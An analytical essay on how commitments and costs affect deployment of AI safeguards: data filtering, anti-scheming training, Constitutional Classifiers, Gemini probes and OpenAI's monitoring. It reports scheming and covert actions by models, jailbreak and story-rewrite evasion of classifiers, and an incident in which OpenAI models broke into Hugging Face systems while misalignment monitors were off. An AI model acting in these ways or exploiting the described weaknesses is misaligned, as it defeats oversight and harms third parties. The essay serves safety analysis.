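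Anthropic ran its own experiment on filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of recognizing harmful documents. A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best on artificial test documents but was too expensive to run over the whole collection, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was almost as accurate. When they added the large model as a second check, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspected that the artificial test documents differed too much from real ones.

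With the small classifier alone, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the margin over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33 per cent

The model showed no significant loss on tests of science, code, prose or general knowledge. Results in mathematics varied with the threshold.

The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the fall of a third is small in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium", don't give the cost of filtering, and leave resistance to fine-tuning for later work. Both groups published in August 2025. The deployment lag for filtering began by then if a test at any scale counts as validation, but neither experiment marks its start if validation requires a frontier model.

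Chen and colleagues link their work to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which they say commits the company in advance to limiting the spread of harmful information by its models. This is some evidence that a commitment can direct research towards a method before anyone needs it, but not that Anthropic put the method into a product any sooner.

### Filtering in released models

OpenAI was already using a form of filtering when the two experiments appeared. In August 2025, Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* quoted the company's documentation for a model whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI had used existing filters to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The lag for this model, counted from the public experiments, was zero or less. However, EleutherAI complained that developers who report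 filtering don't describe their methods, how much data they remove or the effect. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was as thorough as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

Documents from 2026 are no more specific. Anthropic's descriptions of the training data for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both mention "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean the filter that Chen and colleagues tested, or it could mean sorting good writing from bad. The company's European summary for Opus 5 describes measures to remove illegal content but doesn't mention the biology that worries safety researchers, most of which is legal to publish.

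OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the model's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data. Neither statement identifies a subject that OpenAI removed.

Opus 5's test results provide some indirect evidence. The model scored 0.59 on virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. If Anthropic did filter biology from the pretraining data, the model either kept a good deal of virology or could work much of it out from what remained.

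ITPro quotes Anthropic as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cybersecurity capabilities while training Opus 4.7, another 2026 model. The quotation doesn't establish whether Anthropic changed the pretraining data or a later stage. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer might hesitate to filter data in this field because the strong coding ability that is useful for attacks is also what many customers pay for.

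### A method that needs only post-training

Anti-scheming training doesn't have to wait for a new pretraining run. A model schemes when it appears to follow its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research in which researchers trained versions of two existing models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to share its reasoning with people and to refuse a task if it can't comply with the principles.

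The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated settings, built separately from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. On conversations chosen to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell by a much smaller proportion, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, though OpenAI measured this differently and warns against a direct comparison.

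Both results may overstate how well the method works in real use. After the training, the models more often recognized that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition by itself reduces covert behaviour. OpenAI also reported that rare but serious failures remained.

In its account of the experiment, OpenAI doesn't name any released model that uses this training. It does describe other steps to reduce deception in GPT-5, such as training the model to admit its limits when a task is impossible. OpenAI also claims alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra, from pretraining data to reinforcement learning. These could include a later version of anti-scheming training, but the description is too general to confirm that.

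If the method did remain unused, the retraining cycle would be a poor explanation, because OpenAI had already applied the method to two finished models. Doubts about whether it works outside tests would explain a delay better. Five months before publishing the results, OpenAI had added two categories of scheming-related behaviour to its Preparedness Framework, which committed it to studying the risk but not to adopting this method.

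### How much time a commitment saves

A commitment can determine whether a method is ready for the next training run, but it can't make that run start sooner. Suppose runs start every *T* months and researchers validate a method at a random moment. The time until the next start, *u*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and *T*. Deciding to use the method and preparing it take *d* months, where *d* is less than *T*.

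If *u* is at least *d*, the method is ready for the next run anyway, and removing *d* saves nothing. If *u* is less than *d*, the method misses that run and has to wait for the one after it, at *u* + *T*. A commitment that removed *d* would get the method into the earlier run and save a full *T* months. The chance that *u* is less than *d* is *d*/*T*, so the average saving is

(*d*/*T*) × *T* + (1 − *d*/*T*) × 0 = *d*

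Saving a month of preparation brings the method into training a month earlier on average, just as it would if training had no fixed schedule. But in any single case, the developer saves either a whole cycle or nothing.

The interval between retraining runs affects how often a commitment shortens the delay and by how much. In the table, a commitment removes six weeks of preparation. The intervals are invented.

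| Months between runs | Chance that the commitment saves time | Months saved when it does | Average saving, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.5% | 12 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 25% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 1.5 |

With yearly pretraining runs, seven out of eight commitments of this kind would save no time, and the eighth would save a year. A researcher who studied one data filter at one company would therefore probably conclude that the commitment had been useless, even if such commitments were worth making. Post-training rounds are more frequent, so most commitments would save some time, but only a modest amount each.

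An advance commitment usually removes only part of the preparation time. In a hypothetical example, preparing a data filter takes 4 months without a commitment and 1 month with one, because managers have already approved the filter and engineers have already built the software to run it. The remaining month is for work that can't start until the method is validated. In this example, pretraining runs start 9 months apart, and each model reaches users 5 months after its run starts.

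Suppose that runs start 3 and 12 months after validation. Without the commitment, the filter is ready in month 4, too late for the first run, so it is included in the second and reaches users in month 17. With the commitment, it is ready in month 1, is included in the first run and reaches users in month 8. The commitment shortens preparation by three months and brings the release forward by nine.

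| First run starts | Release without the commitment | Release with the commitment | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0.5 | Month 14.5 | Month 14.5 | 0 |
| Month 3 | Month 17 | Month 8 | 9 |
| Month 5 | Month 10 | Month 10 | 0 |

The commitment saves nothing if the first run starts in month 5, because the filter is ready by then either way. It also saves nothing if the run starts two weeks in, because even one month of preparation is too long. The commitment helps only if the first run starts between months 1 and 4, which has a probability of 3/9, so the average saving is again 3 months.

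The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that methods become ready at random moments. A research team that knows the training calendar will try to finish before the next run, with or without a commitment. If it usually succeeds, few methods narrowly miss a run and the average saving is smaller than *d*. If researchers tend to publish shortly before a run begins, more methods narrowly miss it and the saving is larger. The effective deadline may also be earlier than the official start, because engineers have to settle the data some time before training.

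### Holding the run

One objection is that a developer can postpone a run instead of missing it by a month. In the example, engineers could hold the first run from month 3 to month 4. The filter would then reach users in month 9, only one month later than with the commitment. On this view, a rigid calendar caused most of the nine-month delay that the commitment appeared to remove.

Holding the run delays everything else in the model by a month, including its new capabilities and any other safeguards that were ready on time. The developer also has to find other work for the computers it had reserved, or pay for them to stand idle. Waiting is easier to accept when the gap is short and the safeguard is important, and much harder if the filter needs another four months or several teams each want a few more weeks. Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks shows that a developer will sometimes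 accept the delay.

By Kydland and Prescott's reasoning, a promise not to begin pretraining without the filter could make a delay less likely, because engineers who expect the company to wait have a reason to finish the filter on time. If they finished late, the company would have to delay pretraining or break its promise.

### Using something else in the meantime

A developer can also release the unfiltered model with safeguards that need no new pretraining. Anthropic says it protects Opus 5 against chemical and biological risks with classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. All of these could be added after pretraining. If they reduce the risk enough, little harm results when the filter misses a pretraining run, and a commitment that gets it into an earlier run is worth less.

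How well the substitute works depends on who controls the weights. When a model runs on a company's own servers, users can't remove an outside classifier, and the company can replace it when someone finds a way around it. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use dangerous information in a passage it had just read, which filtering could not do. The two methods together resisted some attacks better than either did alone, so a developer that uses one still has a reason to add the other.

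Once people can download a model's weights, they can run it on their own machines without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and fine-tune it as they like. Filtering is then much harder to replace, because it was the only safeguard in these tests that still worked after long fine-tuning. If the developer releases an unfiltered model now and filters the next version, the unfiltered one stays in circulation permanently, because the developer can't recall the copies. The same applies if someone steals the weights of a model that a company intended to keep private.

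An outside classifier adds to the cost of every request it checks, even on the company's own servers, whereas a developer pays to filter each collection of text only once.

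## Inference cost

A developer pays to run a classifier on every request, so it may hold back a classifier that works until researchers find a cheaper one. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented case. The company published the cost of an early version at the start of 2025, deployed a version in a product that May, and described a much cheaper design in January 2026.

### Computing, waiting and wrongly blocked requests

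A safeguard that runs on every request takes computing power, can make users wait, and blocks some harmless requests. A developer can get this computing power by buying more chips or by serving fewer customers with the chips it has.

Classifiers can also make users wait for answers. Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, but if a classifier had to read the complete answer first, users would see nothing until the model finished, however many chips the developer owned. Anthropic also runs monitors that check conversations afterwards. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), these can outperform the live classifiers because they have fewer limits on time and computing, but they can't stop an answer that a user has already read.

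Blocking harmless requests mainly affects customers whose work resembles dangerous work, such as chemists and biologists. A developer can block fewer of these requests by raising the score at which the classifier blocks, but then more harmful requests get through. The developer can also exempt trusted customers. Anthropic does this after checking each organization by hand, which takes staff time.

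Engineers can often make a safety classifier cheaper to run only by accepting weaker protection or blocking more harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared classifiers of five sizes trained on the same data and found that larger ones were consistently harder to get around. A developer that wants better protection without blocking more harmless requests may therefore have to pay for a larger classifier.

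### How the classifiers work

The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many example requests and answers for each category. Other software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreak styles, so the classifiers learn to recognize the same content in different forms.

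The developers use these examples and ordinary harmless conversations to fine-tune language models as classifiers. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting data by hand.

In the 2025 design, an input classifier checks the user's request and an output classifier checks the answer. After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read harmless answers as they appear, but a harmful answer may reveal something before the classifier stops it. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, this happened in 1.17 per cent of cases.

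### What the early versions cost

In their first prototype, Sharma and colleagues favoured protection over inference cost. The classifiers were fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The reward was up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of the techniques in their 113 reports worked on all ten questions.

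The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have used it in a product. The researchers then built classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and gave them many more examples of harmless content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. This rise was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

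The refusal rate was low partly because the classifiers covered a narrow range of topics. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system built with the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. The 3,000 hours of attacks were made on the prototype, not on the classifiers that need less compute. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

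The researchers estimated the inference overhead of the Haiku classifiers at 23.7 per cent. They counted the tokens each model would process in 1,000 real exchanges and multiplied by the prices Anthropic charges customers, so the estimate measures computing indirectly. The average request was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer only 607, so about 97 per cent of the text the classifiers read came from requests. Most of the overhead came from a smaller model reading long requests a second time.

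If a developer's chips are already fully used, an overhead of *h* divides the number of requests they can serve by 1 + *h*. The fraction lost is

*h* / (1 + *h*)

At 23.7 per cent inference overhead, the same chips can serve about 19 per cent fewer requests (0.237 / 1.237). Chips that could serve 10 million requests a day would serve about 8.1 million. At 1 per cent overhead, they would serve about 9.9 million.

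### How Anthropic reduced the cost

Anthropic then found in further testing that a request and its answer could each look harmless when checked separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query, but the new classifier used 50 per cent more compute because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers too.

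The researchers then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Its inference overhead is

*c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ is the cost of the accurate check and *s* is the share of exchanges that need both. The cheap check can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it never refuses a request by itself.

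In their two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the accurate second one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage system takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that, so the next saving had to come from replacing it.

The researchers replaced it with an activation probe, which only multiplies the main model's internal states by learned weights and sums the results. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, which uses Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier paper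 by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, had reported that probes could match a classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size with almost no extra computation.

The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

| Design | *c*₁ | *s* | *c*₂ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier on every exchange | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Small classifier first | 0.33 | 10% | 1 | 0.43 |
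| Probe first | about 0 | 5.5% | 1 | 0.055 |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe cuts the inference cost from 0.43 to 0.055 units, consistent with the reported eightfold reduction. The saving would be smaller for a service used mainly by biologists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did and would send more of that service's traffic to the expensive check.

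Cunningham and colleagues compared the computation used by four systems, setting the amount used by separate input and output classifiers at 100. They counted a weakness as serious if an attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
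| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The last system's reported 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four systems. Relative to separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic put the new system's inference overhead at roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the one used for the 23.7 per cent estimate. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a larger model's computation, so the change of model may explain part of the difference between the two percentages.

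The newest system's refusal rate was 0.05 per cent, about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent of live traffic that separate classifiers with newer settings refused. Anthropic reported a larger drop of 87 per cent because it compared the newest system with the original, which had a rate of 0.38 per cent. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the newest system.

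Protection doesn't seem to have weakened as costs fell, although the numbers are small. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the system with the probe and found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. If that system had been as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, they would have found one or none about half the time. The result is consistent with equal protection at an eighth of the cost, but it is weak evidence that protection improved.

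### Whether adoption waited for the cheaper version

Anthropic announced the first classifiers on 3 February 2025 and deployed classifiers based on them with Claude Opus 4 in May, less than four months later. It tested the version with the probe on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and published the results in January. Cunningham and colleagues call this test a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live requests without acting on them, so the test doesn't show that this version was already in routine use. The May deployment came at least seven months before the test ended.

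Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the classifiers used with Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. It describes their computing overhead as "moderate" without giving a figure. The deployment safeguards report says these classifiers were smaller than those in the February challenge and were set to block fewer harmless requests.

The deployed version was probably close to the system that Cunningham and colleagues later used as their baseline of 100. That system had an input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller output classifier, and they tested it on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's May 2025 report also describes testing its new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 before Opus 4 launched. If the two systems were the same, Anthropic began using the classifiers when they cost about 29 times as much to run as the later version.

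The exact overhead in May 2025 is harder to establish. It may have been below 23.7 per cent, because Opus 4 costs more to run than the Sonnet model in the original estimate. But if the later system's overhead of about 1 per cent is 3.5 per cent of the earlier system's, the earlier figure would be about 29 per cent. Because the 1 per cent is rounded, that estimate could be anywhere from about 14 to 43 per cent.

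Anthropic waited for some improvements before the launch. It never deployed the prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic, and it reduced the size of the classifiers and the range of subjects they covered. In an automated test, the release version blocked 98.3 per cent of successful attacks collected from earlier testing, compared with 93.1 per cent for the older system, although the company acknowledged that smaller classifiers could weaken protection. Anthropic therefore adopted the classifiers when their cost was tolerable but still far from negligible.

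Some evidence suggests that the Responsible Scaling Policy was a reason for this. Sharma and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they did the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. Anthropic said in the February announcement that the classifiers might allow it to release models that had passed the policy's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It activated them for Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing whether the model had reached that threshold.

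### Paying a cost and reducing it

A commitment can change what managers compare the cost of a safety method with, but it can't reduce the cost of the computation. Suppose a request brings in $2.00 and costs $1.00 to answer, and a classifier adds 23.7 cents to that cost. If the company has made no commitment, managers compare a profit of 76.3 cents with the classifier to $1.00 without it, so the classifier looks like a loss. If the company has promised not to release the model without the classifier, and managers expect it to keep that promise, they compare the 76.3 cents to making no profit because the model isn't released.

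The argument is weaker when profits are small. If the same request brings in only $1.10, the company loses 13.7 cents each time someone uses the protected model. It then has to raise its price, delay the release or abandon the promise. In its account of the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", but that this might not hold for the safeguards more capable models will need.

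A simple calculation separates accepting a cost from lowering it. Suppose the overhead starts at *h*₀ and halves every *m* months, and the developer adopts the safeguard once the overhead falls to *h*\*, the highest it will accept. If *h*₀ is above *h*\*, the wait in months is

*m* × log₂(*h*₀ / *h*\*)

A commitment to pay raises *h*\*, while research into cheaper methods shortens *m*. Published estimates of the inference cost fell from 23.7 to about 1 per cent in roughly 11 months, which would be a halving every 2.4 months. This rate is only illustrative, because the two estimates are for different models and the cost fell in a few large steps.

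| Highest overhead the developer accepts | Wait if costs halve every 2.4 months | Wait if costs halve every 4.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 5% | 5.4 months | 10.8 months |
| 1% | 11.0 months | 21.9 months |

A developer that accepts a 25 per cent inference cost can start deployment immediately, however slow the research is. One that accepts at most 1 per cent waits 11 months even if research is fast, and almost two years if it is half as fast. Raising the acceptable cost can therefore remove this delay, while faster research only shortens it.

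The calculation treats the acceptable cost and the speed of research as independent, but they may affect each other. A developer waiting for a cheaper classifier pays nothing in the meantime. Once it runs an expensive one, it has a reason to reduce its monthly bill, and its engineers can see from live traffic which requests cause most of the cost.

Willingness to pay also has limits. In its deployment safeguards report, Anthropic listed more expensive classifiers as a possible response if jailbreaks became too common or too hard to fix, but not as a commitment. If that happened, managers would still have to decide whether to pay for them.

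### Whether the cost would have fallen anyway

Any company has a commercial reason to reduce its computing costs. In February 2025, before using the classifiers in a product, Anthropic said it was already working to reduce refusals and the amount of compute the classifiers needed. Other developers reached similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to find conversations about high-risk subjects such as biology, and runs a more compute-intensive check only on those. However, OpenAI had its own safety framework, so its example doesn't show what a developer without any commitment would have done.

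The sources of the savings are a better indication. Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade cut inference cost 5.4-fold. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to updating the accurate classifier, which benefited from a newer base model and more efficient software. Anthropic would probably have wanted much of that progress for its ordinary products. Adding the lightweight first stage accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, and the probe cut the cost a further 8-fold. Together, these two additions reduced the cost about 14-fold.

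Those changes required research specifically into recognizing harmful exchanges, and a company has little commercial reason to do that research unless it expects to run the classifiers. If it has no obligation to use them, it can save the whole cost of running them by switching them off.

Anthropic accepted a 50 per cent higher computing cost for the exchange classifier in return for better protection, and the researchers' refusal figures suggest that it ran that system on live traffic before the cheaper ones replaced it. This also counts against the idea that Anthropic was only trying to save money. It doesn't prove that the policy was responsible, because the company might have acted to protect its reputation or because its staff cared about the risk.

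In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic said that the policy had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, but did not credit the policy with making them cheaper. Most plausibly, the commitment gave Anthropic a reason to run the classifiers, and ordinary commercial motives then helped reduce their cost. Engineers have to refit the probe to each new model, which offsets some of the saving.

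## Engineering integration

Engineering integration is the work of taking a safeguard that works at an acceptable cost and making it run reliably in a live product, everywhere that people or software use the model. A frontier model may answer requests in a chat application, through an interface that other companies build products on, in a coding agent (a program that lets the model write and run code by itself) and on partners' platforms. The developer's own staff also use the model, and researchers run unreleased versions in training and tests. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, reports that some developers use risk forecasts to plan when to start work on safeguards, because the time and resources required vary so much.

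Integration is complete only when the slowest route has the safeguard. If engineers need two months for the chat application, three for the interface and seven for a partner's platform, integration takes seven months, even if most users are protected after three. Covering most traffic in the meantime can give a false sense of security, because a person who wants harmful help can look for the route without the safeguard.

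### Fitting probes to Gemini

A method can do well in research and then fail on the inputs a product receives, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini, its main family of models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble ordinary questions from security professionals and students, so a classifier can easily block legitimate users.

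They used activation probes. If *x* is the list of numbers that a middle layer of the model produces for a token, and *w* is the probe's learned weights, the simplest probe averages the weighted sums over all *n* tokens:

score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

The probe flags an input if its score passes a threshold. The researchers trained the probe on about 3,200 labelled examples, nearly all of them short. It missed 14 per cent of short attacks. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and the probe missed 99 per cent of the harmful requests that the researchers placed among large amounts of computer code.

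The averaging explains this failure. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up less than 0.01 per cent of an input of 900,000 tokens, so it barely moves the average. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, has a similar problem. If it gives each of the 50 harmful tokens 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, they carry 84 per cent of the total weight in an input of 1,000 tokens (5,000 out of 5,950), but about 0.6 per cent in an input of 900,000. The attention probe in the study missed 10 per cent of short attacks and 88 per cent of long ones.

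A probe can instead use the highest score anywhere in the input. Harmless text can't dilute that score, but a long input gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44 per cent of harmless long inputs.

Training an attention probe on long inputs solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much. The probe missed only 1.3 per cent of long attacks. A probe learns from the model's internal states for every token, and the states for a collection of million-token inputs don't fit in the memory of the chips that train it, so the engineers had to write software to move the data in and out in small batches. Google DeepMind would probably have to pay much of this cost again whenever it refitted the probe to a new model.

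Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. The probe they selected computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages as its score. Harmless text elsewhere in the input can't lower the score of a harmful stretch, and averaging over ten tokens makes one odd token less likely to set off an alarm. It missed 3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long inputs.

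Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe with an overall error of 2.53 per cent, close to the 2.38 per cent of the attention probe trained on long inputs. The overall error is an average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless. AlphaEvolve used some long inputs to compare candidates, so this design didn't come from short inputs alone.

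### Combining a probe with a larger model

The selected probe had an overall error of 2.64 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same inputs, had an error of 2.04 per cent but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The researchers then combined the two in a cascade. The probe clears inputs with low scores and, unlike the cheap check in Anthropic's cascade, also flags those with high scores by itself. Flash judges only the uncertain inputs in between, fewer than a tenth of the total.

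The best combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The accuracy improved because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged 14 per cent of harmless security questions, twice the probe's rate, but missed about half as many attacks spread over several turns of conversation as the probe did. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

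Deliberate evasion remained a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them and Flash missed 21 per cent. The probe also missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns, perhaps because the training data included only 41 such conversations. The study covered only what users send to the model, so it doesn't show whether a probe could stop a harmful answer partway through.

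Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They don't say how long this took or what share of traffic the probes cover, but their acknowledgements give some idea of the labour. The paper's seven authors thank fifteen other people by name for adding probes to the product.

### Six tasks at Anthropic

Much work remains once researchers have a good classifier. Running Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, involves six tasks across many parts of the company. Engineers connect the classifiers to the production systems, make those systems run smoothly and cheaply, and update them as the classifiers change. Other staff respond to customer complaints about blocked requests and decide which customers to exempt. Anthropic also has to work with partners that serve its models on their own platforms, so that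 these partners use the same rules and classifiers.

Each task includes some work that a company can do before it has a particular method and some that it can't.

| Task | Possible before the method exists | Has to wait for the method or model |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the classifier | Code that sends requests and answers to a checker and acts on the verdict | Supplying whatever the chosen method reads, such as internal states |
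| Running it smoothly and cheaply | Targets for speed and cost, spare computing capacity | Measuring the real delays and costs, and reducing them |
| Updating production systems | A way to swap classifiers without interrupting the product | Testing and releasing each new version |
| Handling complaints | A reporting channel and trained staff | Learning which harmless requests the classifier blocks |
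| Deciding on exemptions | Criteria, identity checks, review of known customers | Cases that the criteria didn't foresee |
| Working with partners | Contract terms and a shared technical interface | Installing and testing each version on each platform |

Exemptions are probably the easiest to prepare. A biology company's need to discuss pathogens doesn't depend on whether the safeguard is a probe or a separate classifier, so staff can check the company months ahead. Reducing a classifier's running cost is much harder to do in advance, because engineers need a working version to find out what makes it slow.

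Much of this work must also be repeated for each new model. Suppose the generic part of integration takes two months and each model needs two more months of fitting and testing. Protecting five models in succession then takes 2 + 5 × 2 = 12 months of work. A commitment that gets the generic part finished early brings the first safeguard forward by two months. It doesn't speed up work on the other four models, because the generic part would have been finished by then anyway. The more often a company releases models, the smaller the share of integration work that early preparation can remove.

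Some preparation also suits only one design. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend storing the model's internal states on disk, which let them try new probes quickly. Anthropic's researchers recommend generating the states afresh during training, because their probe reads many layers and the stored data would take up many times as much space. A company that had built a large storage system in advance would have been well prepared only for Google DeepMind's probe. Labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests are safer to prepare in advance, since engineers can use the same text to train either kind of probe, or a separate classifier, for any later model.

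### Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring

A developer can use a safeguard every day in one setting and leave it out of another. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had several safeguards that could have blocked or detected this. It used classifiers to stop dangerous cybersecurity requests from customers. Codex, its coding product, offered a mode in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of deception or unauthorized action.

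OpenAI had switched off the classifiers for this test because they would have hidden the abilities it wanted to measure. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI has given two slightly different accounts of its earlier monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it wrote that monitoring had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on their reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In its technical report on the incident, published eight days later, it described the focus as internal coding "rather than research workloads". By either account, many research runs in which models could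 use tools lacked this monitoring.

OpenAI then extended the monitoring in stages. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* gives the monitoring's coverage at the end of October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives it for November.

| Date in 2026 | Coverage of the monitoring |
|---|---|
| Before the incident | Mainly internal coding agents, with some frontier training runs on one account |
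| 18 August | Required for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools |
| 26 August | Stated goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools |
| 29–30 October | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |
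| 18 November | Frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools |

By its own account, OpenAI had complete coverage of tool use in its internal deployments four months after the incident, and covered "most" of it in external ones. "Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

OpenAI reported that the new security standards caused great cost and delays to its research. It estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. Staff were also adding stronger barriers between models and the internet, and had to examine research workloads one at a time before letting them resume. On 18 August, engineers had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to the new environments.

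### How the expanded monitoring has performed

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four successive layers of automated checks: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's recent work, an investigating agent that reconstructs the case, and a further automated investigation for sensitive workloads. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes because of the probes' sensitivity and go straight to the reviewing model. OpenAI therefore runs this more resource-intensive check on all of that traffic.

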